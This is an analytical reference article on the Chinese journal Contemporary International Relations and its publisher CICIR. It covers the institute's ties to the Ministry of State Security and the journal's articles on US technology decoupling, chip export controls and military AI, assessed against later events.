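# Contemporary International Relations (现代国际关系): the CICIR journal and its writing on AI and technology rivalry

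## The journal, its publisher and its ties to the state

*Contemporary International Relations* (现代国际关系, *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi*) is a Chinese journal of world politics published by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body in Beijing with ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its Chinese and English editions are separate periodicals with their own serial numbers and only partly the same contents. Foreign analysts follow the journal because CICIR also writes confidential reports for the Chinese leadership, so an article may come from the same office as a briefing for the Politburo. It is harder to judge how far such an article reflects official thinking.

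### The two editions

Much of what outsiders know about the journal comes from *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) by the Open Source Center, a US government office that analysed foreign media. The profile is dated 25 August 2011, though some later accounts date it to 2009. The US government did not release it. Aftergood (2011), in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center*, pointed out that Americans who wanted to read such reports had to rely on unauthorised disclosures. The compilers used only selected media, not secret information, and did not coordinate with other parts of the US government.

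The Chinese edition first appeared in 1981, according to the profile. It became a quarterly in 1986, went to six issues a year in 1992 and has been a monthly since 1993. Oriprobe, a journal supplier, also lists *Contemporary International Relations* (ISSN 1000-6192) as starting in 1981.

The English edition (ISSN 1003-3408) began in 1990 as a single-sheet pamphlet, became a regular monthly in 1992 and has come out every two months since 2006. These dates come from the journal's own "About Us" text, which appears in a Chinese directory for authors, 万维书刊网's *现代国际关系(英文版)(Contemporary International Relations)*. The directory's Chinese blurb on the same page puts the founding in 1986, possibly by confusion with the year the Chinese edition became a quarterly. One library catalogue record, *Contemporary international relations*, dates volume 1 to 1991 and the change to six issues a year to 2007,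 while the Finnish catalogue Finna gives 1990 for the start and 2007 for the change. If the pamphlet had no volume numbers until its second year, that would explain the 1991 date, but this is a guess.

The Open Source Center found that only 16 percent of the articles in the English edition in the eighteen months to December 2010 had originated in the Chinese edition, while 43 percent were translations from Chinese journals. One contributor wrote on 万维书刊网 in 2016 that, after a submission to the Chinese edition, the editors had asked for an English version, which they published some months later.

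### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

CICIR is older than the ministry. David Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), traces its roots to the Chinese Communists' intelligence work during the war with Japan. Their targets included the Dixie Mission, a group of American observers at the Communist base in Yan'an. CICIR grew out of a research section of the party's International Liaison Department and became an institute in 1965. During the Cultural Revolution, when the universities and the other institutes closed, CICIR sent its staff to the countryside in stages so that a core group could keep working. That group apparently helped the leadership prepare for the visits of Kissinger and Nixon. In 1980 CICIR became an "open" unit, permitted to meet foreigners, and its website dates the institute from that year.

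The ministry was founded in 1983 (Shambaugh gives 1982) and took over CICIR's administration and budget from the start. CICIR's main customer, though, was the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, where senior leaders coordinate foreign policy. According to Shambaugh, the leadership moved CICIR back under the party's Central Committee in 1999, but the ministry kept paying most of its bills. Bonnie Glaser and Phillip Saunders's *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes* (2002), published in the same issue of *The China Quarterly* as Shambaugh's article, simply places CICIR under the ministry.

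Sources disagree about whether CICIR is a bureau of the MSS or a separate body that supplies the ministry with analysis, a dispute that goes back to two Hong Kong magazines. *Cheng Ming* claimed in 1996 and 1997 that CICIR was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". *Chien Shao* replied in 2006 that CICIR did intelligence research for the ministry but was not that bureau. According to *Chien Shao*, CICIR had been the eighth bureau of an older party organ, the Central Investigation Department, and its status changed when that department merged with the police's counter-intelligence arm to form the MSS. The magazine said the ministry's own eighth bureau follows and arrests foreign spies.

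Neither magazine is a strong source. The Open Source Center, which retells the dispute, warned that *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalise and that *Chien Shao* reported in a similar style. In 2009 *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. This deserves more weight because mainland media almost never mention the tie, but the word fits either reading. Later writers on espionage have settled on a different bureau number. Alex Joske's book *Spies and Lies* (2022), for example, treats CICIR as the public face of the 11th Bureau. Usage is still loose. *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)*, a web page of summaries from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls CICIR both "a bureau of" the ministry and "affiliated with" it.

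Whether CICIR is a bureau of the ministry or a subordinate institute matters less to the journal's readers than the literature suggests. Either would answer to the ministry and supply it with analysis, and the journal's editorial department is part of CICIR in both cases. The distinction might affect whether readers see the staff as intelligence officers with academic titles or as academics employed by an intelligence agency, but there is little public evidence on this. The Open Source Center found only one senior official with a career in both CICIR and the ministry, Geng Huichang, who was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and became minister in 2007. It also found that nearly half of CICIR's leaders had taught or studied at the University of International Relations, which the government set up in 1964 to train intelligence personnel. Shambaugh wrote, without giving details, that all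 of CICIR's leaders in 2002 had long careers in the intelligence service.

Shambaugh also called CICIR a "Soviet-style intelligence organ" in the 2002 article. Later writers often credit the phrase to the Open Source Center, whose profile was quoting him. He thought CICIR would remain such an organ as long as the ministry paid most of its bills and the leading group was its main customer. In the same passage, he described an institution with an identity crisis, unsure whether to be an intelligence agency or a more independent think tank.

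### How much influence CICIR has

The two *China Quarterly* articles differ on CICIR's influence. Shambaugh opens with CICIR as the example of an institute whose influence had fallen. The decline began in the mid-1990s, and Shambaugh offers two tentative reasons: senior analysts had died or retired without replacements of the same quality, and the Foreign Ministry had come to dominate decisions. CICIR had also lacked a top-level patron since former premier Li Peng. Some of its best younger people, such as Yan Xuetong and Chu Shulong, had left, and many others were "desperately trying to leave".

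CICIR looks much stronger in Glaser and Saunders's account. They describe it as the largest and best-funded civilian institute, with roughly 300 researchers and several direct channels to every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body. It briefed those members before their foreign trips and was the only institute known to send the leadership a daily intelligence brief, a page or two on the day's most important event. Its researchers had a special room for party, government and even many military documents, which no other civilian institute could offer. Glaser and Saunders compare its analytical role to that of the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence.

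Both accounts can be right, because they address different questions. Glaser and Saunders mostly describe access, and they add that whether a CICIR report has any effect depends on its topic and on whether a leader's staff flag it for attention. Shambaugh, who is concerned with whether anyone was persuaded, acknowledges CICIR's advantages in size, sources and proximity to the leadership but thinks it had less influence than before. A forum of Chinese think tanks ranked CICIR sixth in the country in 2006, but this does not settle the matter, because the ranking was based partly on output, counted as the reports and consultations that each institute had supplied to the government.

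This evidence is more than twenty years old and predates Xi Jinping's rule. The assessments from 2020 onward are shorter and rest on less evidence. In *China's think tanks*, a newspaper column from August 2020, Lee Seong-hyon explains CICIR's double line of authority as normal Chinese practice: CICIR belongs to a state ministry but also falls under a party group, which Xi headed by then, and the party ranks higher. Scholars compete fiercely to reach the top leader, and most reports must first get past the Central Committee's General Office, but Lee writes that CICIR "is known to have" a separate channel. CSIS credits CICIR with "significant influence" on how state and party leaders think about foreign policy. Neither Lee nor CSIS names a decision that CICIR's advice changed. It seems safe to say little more than that CICIR's reports reach the top leaders.

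### Who writes for the journal

Many of the journal's articles come from outside CICIR. By the Open Source Center's count, CICIR's own researchers contributed 26 percent of the articles in the Chinese edition between June 2009 and December 2010, while authors from prominent universities and other think tanks contributed 36 percent. CICIR staff wrote a larger share of the English edition, over half, and foreign scholars wrote 11 percent. These figures are old, but recent issues show a similar mixture. In 2026 the journal ran six pieces from a seminar on the US military action against Venezuela. Two authors came from CICIR, and one each from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Central Party School and the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (Xu Shuai, who wrote about the tactics of the raid). Doctoral students also publish in the journal, usually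 with a senior co-author.

The English edition's "About Us" text includes a disclaimer, common in academic journals, that the views in it are "those of the individual authors" and not necessarily those of the journal or of CICIR. The same text also lists presenting the views of CICIR researchers as a primary purpose of the journal. The two statements are compatible if the disclaimer means only that no single article is an institutional position. The disclaimer does not show that the authors write without supervision. Glaser and Saunders report that articles in open Chinese journals go through political vetting, and that some analysts are reluctant to publish their real views there for that reason.

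### Published articles and internal reports

Glaser and Saunders list six routes by which an analyst's ideas can reach Chinese policy makers, in rough order of importance. Internal reports come first, and academic articles and books come last, after small policy meetings, informal consultations, closed conferences and media appearances. Internal reports can include classified information and detailed recommendations, but both are usually removed before an article is published openly. A journal article that gives no advice is therefore weak evidence that its author has none.

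CICIR reportedly has restricted periodicals too, though this rests on an old claim by one magazine. *Cheng Ming* claimed in 1996 that CICIR produced two restricted bulletins for senior government and army units. It said one appeared every ten days and covered world politics and policy toward China, while the other appeared every three or four days and carried extracts from foreign speeches, documents and newspapers.

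A better-documented case dates from the first months of the pandemic. *Internal Chinese report warns Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus* (Reuters, 4 May 2020) described a CICIR report that the ministry had presented in early April to leaders including Xi. (Lee credits the story to the *South China Morning Post*.) The report concluded that global hostility to China was at its highest since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. It said Washington saw China's rise as a threat and was trying to undermine public confidence in the Communist Party. It warned of resistance to Belt and Road investment projects and said China should prepare, in the worst case, for armed confrontation with the United States. One person who knew of the report told Reuters that some in Chinese intelligence saw it as their version of the Novikov Telegram, the Soviet ambassador's 1946 dispatch on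 American ambitions.

Only a description of this report leaked, though people often call it a leaked report. Reuters had not seen the paper and relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of it. Its reporters could not establish how far the assessment matched the leaders' own views or whether it would affect policy, and the Foreign Ministry said that it had no relevant information. Reuters also wrote that CICIR had been within the Ministry of State Security "until 1980", but that ministry did not yet exist then. With those reservations, the episode shows how an internal report differs from a journal article. This report went to a handful of readers within weeks of the events, and it listed war as a contingency to plan for. It was also presented under the ministry's authority, whereas a journal article is published under its author's name.

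### How much of the journal concerns AI

Very little of the journal appears to concern AI or technology, judging by the material that is easy to check. NCPSSD's *Contemporary International Relations*, an entry in a Chinese social sciences database, lists the contents of English issue 6 of 2025. Its five articles cover China's Global Governance Initiative, the future of the West, the decline of American democracy, technology cooperation between the United States and India, and Russia's turn to the east. One of the five titles mentions technology and none mentions AI. NAPSTIC's *现代国际关系(英文版)*, an entry in another database, gives abstracts for an earlier English issue, published after the Central Committee's plenum of July 2024. None of that issue's titles mentions either subject. The translations show a similar pattern. CSIS translates Chinese policy writing into English, and its page for the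 journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, has seven pieces, on subjects such as Latin America, German debates about China, and deterrence over Taiwan. The six Venezuela pieces are on its separate page for CICIR.

| Sample | Pieces | On technology | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English edition, issue 6 of 2025 (NCPSSD) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| English edition, issue after July 2024 (NAPSTIC) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
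| Translations on the journal's page (CSIS) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Translations from the Venezuela seminar (CSIS) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

One of the twenty-three pieces is about technology, and none is about AI. The sample is small, and it is far from random because CSIS's translators choose what they think American readers need and one seminar supplies a quarter of the pieces. The count is based on titles for the two issues and on CSIS's summaries for the translations, so an article on deterrence could well discuss AI. The monthly Chinese edition, which prints far more, may have a different balance. Still, anyone who knows the journal only through its AI articles has a distorted picture of it. Its main subject is the United States, which accounted for 53 percent of the Chinese edition's articles on foreign affairs in the Open Source Center's survey.

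The journal also gives considerable space to security doctrine, and its later articles on AI borrow the doctrine's vocabulary. Three of the five articles in the NAPSTIC issue expound holistic national security (总体国家安全观), Xi's doctrine that security covers the economy, technology, culture and other fields as well as defence. This definition is broad enough to include almost any article on chips or algorithms. Chen Xiangyang's article, according to its abstract, follows the doctrine through a series of party meetings, from the one that decided to create a National Security Commission to the plenum of 2024. Han Liqun and Huang Zheng write on the companion principle of development and security together (统筹发展和安全), which holds that neither growth nor safety may be given up for the other. CICIR has an institutional stake in the doctrine, having opened a research centre for it in April 2021.

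### Four questions for any article

A reader assessing an article can first check the author's job, because CICIR department heads may also write for the Politburo and university professors usually do not. The journal's contents list may not give this information. The Open Source Center's profile lists Fu Xiaoqiang, the lead author in English issue 6 of 2025, as head of CICIR's counter-terrorism centre, but the issue's contents list does not mention that position.

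Whether an article repeats official wording also affects what it is evidence of. Chen's abstract switches at one point to the party's voice: "All of us in the Party should never forget our original aspiration." Such a text is good evidence of the official line but almost no evidence of its author's own views. Scholars outside CICIR also take up official phrases. At a meeting with President Trump in China on 14 May 2026, Xi proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the new description of relations between the two countries. Eight days later, *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026), a notice from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, announced an article on the idea in the journal's May Chinese edition, by the centre's director, Da Wei, and a doctoral student, Zhou Wuhua.

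The title of that article also refers to an era of "two cores and many poles" (双核多极), a phrase that is not in Xi's formula as the centre relays it. Such phrases are relevant to the third question, whether the article proposes anything new. New ideas tend to be modest and to appear alongside the approved terms, but they can go further. In Glaser and Saunders' best example, from a different journal, Shi Yinhong, a professor in Beijing, proposed a collective security system for East Asia even if it restricted China's use of force against Taiwan. His proposal opened a debate on a subject that had been taboo.

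The last test is whether policy later moved the same way. Shambaugh thought the Chinese institutes' journals were valuable as "early warning indicators". His example was the government's 2000 defence white paper, whose harsh criticism of the United States surprised many analysts, although several institute journals had previewed the specifics over the previous year. This sequence does not show that the articles influenced the policy. Their authors may have known what was coming, or may have published a milder version of what they had already sent to their superiors in internal reports. The articles would be just as useful in either case to someone trying to anticipate Beijing.

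## Articles on US technology policy toward China

The monthly Chinese edition has followed American technology policy more closely than the English contents lists suggest. Sun Haiyong wrote in it about American pressure on Chinese technology in January 2019, Li Zheng about the causes of decoupling a year later, and Shen Yi and Mo Fei about the Biden administration's strategy in September 2022. Liu Jin (2024) wrote about the same strategy in issue 1, in *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* ("The tiered character of the Biden administration's technology strategy toward China"). Liu was a doctoral student at Nankai University with a grant from China's National Social Science Fund, and was not on CICIR's staff. The article is therefore better evidence of what the journal's editors chose to publish than of what CICIR was telling the leadership.

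The subject is technology decoupling (科技脱钩), the cutting of trade, investment and research ties between the US and China in advanced technology. Its main instrument is the export control, a rule that bars companies from selling listed goods abroad without a government licence. According to Liu, the first Trump administration wanted to decouple across the board, while the Biden administration continued decoupling but ranked technologies, tools and partner countries and treated each rank differently. The Chinese term for this approach is 梯次化 ("tiered"). The journal's English abstract, which NAPSTIC reproduces, uses the phrase "laddering decoupling".

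### What "tiered" means

Liu finds tiers in the policy's aims, scope, path, tools and means. On aims, Liu argues that Trump's officials concentrated on weakening China by cutting off components and restricting people, whereas Biden's put strengthening the United States first, under Secretary of State Antony Blinken's formula "invest, align, compete". The evidence includes a federal research budget of $210 billion for 2024, the promotion of the White House science adviser to cabinet rank, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Weakening China remains the real purpose in Liu's account. Citing Shen and Mo's 2022 article, Liu describes strengthening the United States as a cheaper and slower way to achieve it.

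The scope of Washington's technology protection follows the principle of "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few technologies strictly and leaving the rest fairly open. Liu relies on two American policy groups to show how these technologies are ranked. The Center for a New American Security proposed four levels, with AI and quantum computing at the top. The China Strategy Group sorted technologies by strategic function and classed chips as both a "choke point", because a whole field depends on technology that someone else controls, and an "accelerator", because progress in chips speeds up everything else. Neither document was government policy, and both appeared before Biden took office. Biden's executive order of August 2023, which restricted American investment in China's semiconductor and microelectronics, quantum information, and AI sectors, is much better evidence of US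 policy.

The account of path has the clearest content, because it states a rule that a reader could check against cases.

| Relative position | American response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| US ahead, China well behind | Protect the lead | Chip design and key chipmaking equipment |
| US ahead, gap closing | Work with allies | 5G and quantum communication |
| China ahead | Catch up | Batteries for electric vehicles |

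AI has no place in this scheme, although it ranks highest by scope. The 5G example is also doubtful. The United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment, so it is hard to see what lead it was defending.

The tools come in three kinds. Investment tools include subsidies and tax credits. For chips, the administration hoped a little over $50 billion of federal money would attract $200–400 billion from private companies. Regulatory tools include laws, new offices and technical standards. Tools of suppression include export controls, investment screening and blacklists, and Liu thinks Washington used these more as the rivalry grew. In 2023 the Commerce Department's export control bureau carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks, which establish whether a foreign buyer uses goods as declared. It also added more than 465 entities from China, Russia and elsewhere to its control lists.

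Liu uses "means" to refer to the use of other countries. The countries closest to Washington are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, which have advanced industries and a say in technical standards. The next group is Southeast Asian countries that can take over production from China, such as Malaysia, which handles about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing. The outer group has minerals. Chile has about half of the world's lithium reserves, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 74 percent of the world's cobalt. The list leaves out the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This is a serious omission in an article about chips and alliances, and it also matters for the forecast.

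According to these tiers, Washington uses its harshest tools and recruits the most partners when a technology directly affects American security. For other technologies, it applies less pressure and may even cooperate.

### Why the strategy took this form

Liu attributes the tiers to a "resonance" of technology, politics and economics. On the technological side, new technologies such as ChatGPT develop faster than the government can organise to regulate them, so it has to regulate in stages. They also tie countries into global production networks, so one country's export controls leave gaps. China could still obtain advanced chips made with processes below 14 nanometres, and it reconfigured existing equipment to get round shortages. Washington could not monitor every technology or block every route around its controls alone, so it chose priorities and asked allies to help.

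Economic pressures within the United States conflicted. Biden wanted to bring manufacturing jobs back, but American technology companies wanted to keep their Chinese customers, whose money also funded research. A tiered policy gives something to both. Here Liu cites a paper by OpenAI researchers as predicting that AI would replace a tenth of the work of about 80 percent of American workers. The researchers made the much weaker estimate that about 80 percent might have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

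In the political part, Liu says that Biden's advisers, who were establishment Democrats, could not support total decoupling. National security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the country should worry less about slowing China down and more about running faster itself. Think tanks supplied policy designs, and their staff moved in and out of government.

Liu does not rank the three causes, but they do not carry equal weight. Leaking controls and companies' interest in the Chinese market constrained both Trump and Biden, so they cannot by themselves explain why the policy changed from Trump to Biden. The advisers did change, and if they were the decisive factor, a different team should have produced a different policy. Trump's return in 2025 offers some chance to test this.

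### The forecast and its reasons

Liu expected the strategy to continue in some form for a long time and to fall short. The Chinese abstract predicts that the strategy cannot *fully* achieve its goals, while the English one says it "fails to achieve its intended targets". The Chinese claim is far more likely to prove right, because hardly any strategy of this size achieves everything.

The first reason is that America's capacity falls short of its ambitions. Liu cites deficits, debt and a hollowed-out industrial base, along with two more specific weaknesses. One is that power over technology policy is divided between the president and Congress, and a policy that rests on an executive order may not survive a change of president. The other is that Washington depends on companies and allies with their own interests. When Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, went to California in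 December 2023 to enlist technology companies against China, they did not respond, because they wanted the Chinese market and doubted that the promised money would come. Allies were also cautious, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea introduced rival subsidies.

The point about allies is only partly right. Japan and the Netherlands hesitated and bargained, but both had joined in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, before the article appeared. They control machines that China cannot easily replace.

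The second reason is that the costs are out of proportion to the gains. Liu counts about $280 billion for the CHIPS and Science Act and $390 billion for the Inflation Reduction Act. New chip controls would add at least 1,600 licence applications a year. Qualcomm lost Huawei as a customer and cut jobs, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 4 percent on the day new controls came out in October 2023.

Much of this is weak. The Inflation Reduction Act mostly paid for clean energy, which the administration wanted for its own sake, so its cost should hardly count as a cost of containing China. One day's share price shows little, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in 2024. Liu also describes an economy threatened by high unemployment and growing at 1.2 percent in late 2023, but unemployment was then below 4 percent and growth that quarter turned out to be above 3 percent. Two figures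 for the Chinese chip market in 2021 also need care. Sales there were $187.7 billion, about a third of the world total. Imports were $432.6 billion, or 77.8 percent of world sales, but that figure includes chips that leave China again inside phones and computers. American companies do depend on China, but the sales figure is a better measure of how much.

The third reason is what Liu calls hegemonic thinking. Liu argues that Washington misreads China's progress as a threat and tries to suppress it, which drives China to innovate and cuts the United States off from shared research. The article is closest to official language here, citing Xi's assurance to Biden in Bali in 2022 that China does not seek to replace the United States and calling the charge that China steals intellectual property a lie. Its only measurable evidence is that China has supposedly risen faster in the World Intellectual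 Property Organization's innovation index since the American campaign began. This gives the argument little support, because the 2023 edition, which Liu cites, placed China twelfth, one place lower than the year before, and China's steepest climb came before 2019.

Liu says in the body of the article that the controls have not slowed China, but in the closing pages calls the tiered strategy more deceptive and more dangerous than Trump's and warns that it will keep obstructing China's access to core technologies. Liu does not reconcile these claims. They could both be true if the controls hurt China at first and help it later by forcing Chinese companies to make what they used to buy. That argument is plausible, but it needs dates and cases to support it.

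### The forecast against later events

The Biden administration kept widening the yard, as Liu had predicted. *拜登的核心中国政策遗产* (Voice of America, 2024), an article on Biden's China policy, listed the measures from the administration's last weeks. On 2 December 2024 it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. On 13 December it raised tariffs on Chinese solar wafers, polysilicon and tungsten, and on 23 December it opened a trade investigation into older types of Chinese chip. Solar wafers and older chips fall well outside the narrow set of advanced technologies that "small yard" implies. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thought the December controls could seriously damage China's attempt to build a world-class chip industry, contrary to Liu's assessment.

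The second Trump administration kept export controls but used them in bargaining. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

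These developments seem to support Liu's remark that executive policy may not outlast a president, as well as the point about companies that want their Chinese customers. They fit Liu's account of causes less well. If Biden's establishment advisers kept Washington from total decoupling, their departure should have brought it nearer, but Trump loosened the rules on AI chips. Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao (2025), writing in another Chinese journal, made a forecast much like Liu's for Trump's second term. They expected policy to continue by inertia at first but thought Washington could not sustain it for long, because American opinion was dividing, allies lacked the motive to help and the gap in national power was shrinking.

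In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight AI models, which anybody can download and run, were some months behind the best publicly available closed models. So the controls did not secure a wide US lead in publicly available models, if that was Washington's aim.

The gap of some months does not show what the controls achieved, however, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead, or, if pressure really does stimulate innovation, they might have been further behind. American open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, even though no export control keeps their makers from buying chips. Evidently much else affects the gap, such as how much a company spends and whether it releases its best model openly.

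Benchmark scores also measure the quality of a single model, while export controls mainly limit how many chips a country can get. A country short of chips can use them to train one excellent model and still have too few to serve many users or run many experiments. Its developers may have stockpiled chips before a rule took effect, rented them abroad or trained their models on the output of American ones. Comparisons of public models also leave out those that companies haven't released. A fair test of the controls would track the gap before and after each rule change, along with the computing power available in each country. It would also examine chip manufacturing separately, since that is the subject of most of Liu's argument.

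### Other explanations of decoupling

Li Zheng, a CICIR researcher, gave a different account of the causes in issue 1 of 2020, which Hoyle (2021) summarises in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of Chinese journal articles on decoupling. Li argues that China's state can direct investment into technologies such as 5G and AI, while Washington cannot order private investors into risky fields with uncertain returns. Li adds that American innovation has moved from the military to private companies since the Cold War. This allowed China to legally acquire technologies with both civilian and military uses, which made new export controls a priority for Washington. In Li's account, China's lead in 5G then gave the Americans a small "Sputnik shock".

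This explanation is better than Liu's in one respect, because it gives Washington an intelligible reason to worry about civilian technology, while Liu finds no legitimate reason. Li also judged China to be ahead in 5G, whereas Liu, four years later, listed it among the technologies in which the United States still led. Li argued that America's main advantage is its openness to foreign technology, skilled people and capital, so decoupling would damage the advantage it was supposed to protect. That argument does not depend on the state of the federal budget and has aged better than Liu's.

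In the same month, Li (2020) published *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out* for English readers on the website China-US Focus. Li recalled the innovation dialogue that the US and Chinese governments had set up in 2010 to promote cooperation and manage the risks of competition. Li called the dialogue far-sighted but disappointing, and expected 2020 to be another critical point.

The journal's articles have become more pessimistic about US-China relations over time, which fits Hoyle's finding for Chinese journals generally. Tao Wenzhao was still optimistic in 2016. In issue 7 of 2018, Wang You and Chen Dingding thought that strategic decoupling had begun but that the two countries could stop it together. They defined decoupling as political and strategic as well as economic, and they agreed with Li and Liu that China's growing strength lay behind the change in American policy. By 2024 Liu took long-term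 rivalry for granted. In the wider literature, Hoyle found a strong consensus that Washington started the decoupling, and little serious engagement with American complaints.

The authors disagree more sharply about alliances. Writing outside the journal, in the *China Daily* column *Plugged in*, Tang Xinhua of Tsinghua University (2024) called a technology alliance the main American strategy for keeping technological supremacy and described "small yard, high fence" as the first step toward it. Liu instead treats allies as a means of maintaining the fence, and as reluctant ones. In an earlier article, Tang divides technological power into a "hard" part (supply chains, infrastructure and critical minerals) and a "soft" part (standards, rules and technical ecosystems). This division helps explain why alliances might matter so much, since a country can build factories alone but needs others to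 adopt its standards. If Tang is right, Washington could lose its lead in a given technology and still set the terms on which everyone uses it, a possibility missing from Liu's forecast.

India is an obvious test of the disagreement, but Liu's three groups of partners do not include it. The journal later published Lou Chunhao and Wang Xuanqing's "Current State and Prospects of the United States-India Technology Cooperation" in its English edition (issue 6 of 2025, pages 71 to 99). How they judged those prospects is not clear from the title. According to the abstract of an article on Indian security policy in the same issue as Liu's, differences between India and its main partners over how to confront China limit India's role in Asia-Pacific security.

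### What they advise China to do

The authors give similar advice. Liu wants China to accept that the competition will be long, keep talking to Washington, manage differences, and "struggle" where it has good grounds. He also wants China to innovate on its own and make breakthroughs in technologies that others could cut off. This advice takes up one sentence at the end of the article and names no technology, budget or ministry, as one would expect if the detailed recommendations go into internal reports. Wang and Chen had also recommended that China become self-reliant while continuing to open to the world, and Hoyle found the same combination across the Chinese literature. In a June 2025 article for China-US Focus, Tang put more weight on the international side and called for cooperation with shared gains.

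Self-reliance and openness conflict when Washington allows chip sales to resume. Access to good American chips helps Chinese AI companies now but takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers. After the H20 went back on sale in 2025, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid it. Liu's advice would support avoiding the chips, but it would equally support buying them while Chinese factories catch up.

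## Articles on military AI and arms control

Washington defends its chip controls partly by citing the military uses of AI, which the journal had covered well before Liu Jin wrote. The widest-ranging example is Feng Yujun and Chen Yu's *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来* ("The great powers' race for the new military revolution and the future of the international security system"). Feng was a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who had earlier headed CICIR's Russia institute, and Chen was an assistant researcher at CICIR working on Russian diplomacy. The article probably appeared in issue 12 of 2018. The copy on Fudan's website doesn't give the journal or issue, but it mentions an American ultimatum to Russia of 4 December 2018, which fits that date.

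### The race and the place of AI in it

Feng and Chen argue that a technological revolution in AI, clean energy, quantum information, virtual reality and biotechnology has set off a military revolution, which the United States leads while Russia and China try to keep up. They follow the race through five fields: nuclear weapons, missile defence, hypersonic weapons (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can get past missile defences), cyber warfare and AI. Only AI is on both lists, so the claim that the technological revolution set off the military one depends almost entirely on it. Yet they discuss AI last, in two paragraphs.

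In those paragraphs, Feng and Chen describe programmes more than results. For the United States, they mention Deep Green, a 2007 Pentagon research programme for intelligent command systems, and the "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which relied on autonomous weapons and robots to keep the American lead. Robert Work, who designed that strategy as deputy secretary of defence, also set up a team to study how AI could track terrorists and find North Korea's mobile missile launchers. Russia had sent combat robots to Syria, and President Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. For China, Feng and Chen quote the government's July 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 and called for AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons.

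Feng and Chen openly count China among the countries in a new arms race, although Chinese officials routinely say that China does not take part in arms races. They discuss China's military spending under that heading, citing an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that it reached $228 billion in 2017, up 110 percent in ten years. They still call the United States the main driver. Their information about Chinese weapons comes from official statements, an American magazine's website and Western scholars, so a foreign reader learns nothing new about the weapons.

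Feng and Chen then argue that the race weakens arms control and makes war more likely. They discuss four treaties. The United States had left the missile defence treaty, the treaty on medium-range missiles was about to collapse, New START (which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) might not survive 2021, and several states had built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their pessimism was mostly justified. The treaty on medium-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START was extended in 2021 but expired in February 2026. But the damage to the treaties came from missile defence, accusations of cheating and bad relations between Washington and Moscow, not from AI.

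Feng and Chen are more persuasive about how new weapons could upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Hypersonic missiles might destroy much of a country's arsenal, and missile defences might stop the rest. An attack that disabled computer networks or blinded satellites could force a government to choose between losing control of its nuclear weapons and using them at once, perhaps without knowing who had attacked. The same reasoning applies to AI, because software that finds mobile launchers threatens the weapons a country relies on to retaliate. Feng and Chen did not make this connection, although they had an example available in Work's team.

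### Technology in the Venezuela raid

A much later article by Xu Shuai, written for the journal's Venezuela seminar, gives some idea of how a Chinese military writer thinks technology wins battles. It discusses the American raid of 3 January 2026 that captured President Nicolás Maduro.

Xu Shuai's *Characteristics and Reflections of the U.S. Military Invasion of Venezuela* never mentions AI. It describes how the Americans spent months gathering intelligence with satellites, drones, cyber tools and informants, and rehearsed in a full-size copy of Maduro's safe house. Electronic-warfare aircraft and cyberattacks then shut down the power grid and civilian communications in Caracas. Missiles and MQ-9A drones hit radar stations and command centres, and helicopters brought in the special forces. Xu adds that the Americans may have used directed-energy weapons, which disable people or equipment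 with a beam. His evidence for this is thin, consisting of an eyewitness account that the White House press secretary had reposted and the recollections of wounded soldiers.

Xu blames Venezuela's defeat on poor counter-intelligence, a holiday rota and equipment that did not work together. He calls long-term infiltration decisive. Venezuela had Russian missiles, Iranian drones and radar from other countries, and the links between finding a target, tracking it and firing were unreliable. The lessons are therefore about informants, readiness and connecting systems, none of which requires a weapon that chooses its own targets.

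AI may have played a part in the raid. Armed forces rarely disclose what their software did, and AI that sorts satellite pictures or intercepted calls would be hidden within what Xu calls intelligence. Xu's piece is also a short seminar contribution about one operation against a weak opponent. But in his account the Americans won with mostly familiar equipment, used in the right order. This is a useful corrective to Feng and Chen, who expected the first state to make the decisive breakthrough to gain an advantage that others could hardly offset with numbers or better strategy.

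### Whether treaties can restrain the new weapons

Feng and Chen think the future depends on how fast technology develops and spreads, whether the great powers cooperate, and whether they can build a new system of arms control and keep regional wars such as Syria's from becoming direct clashes. They noticed that most advances in AI came from internet companies, and expected large companies and their owners to gain influence over military policy, and perhaps armed forces of their own. The prediction about influence looks good now that governments depend on a few companies for the strongest models.

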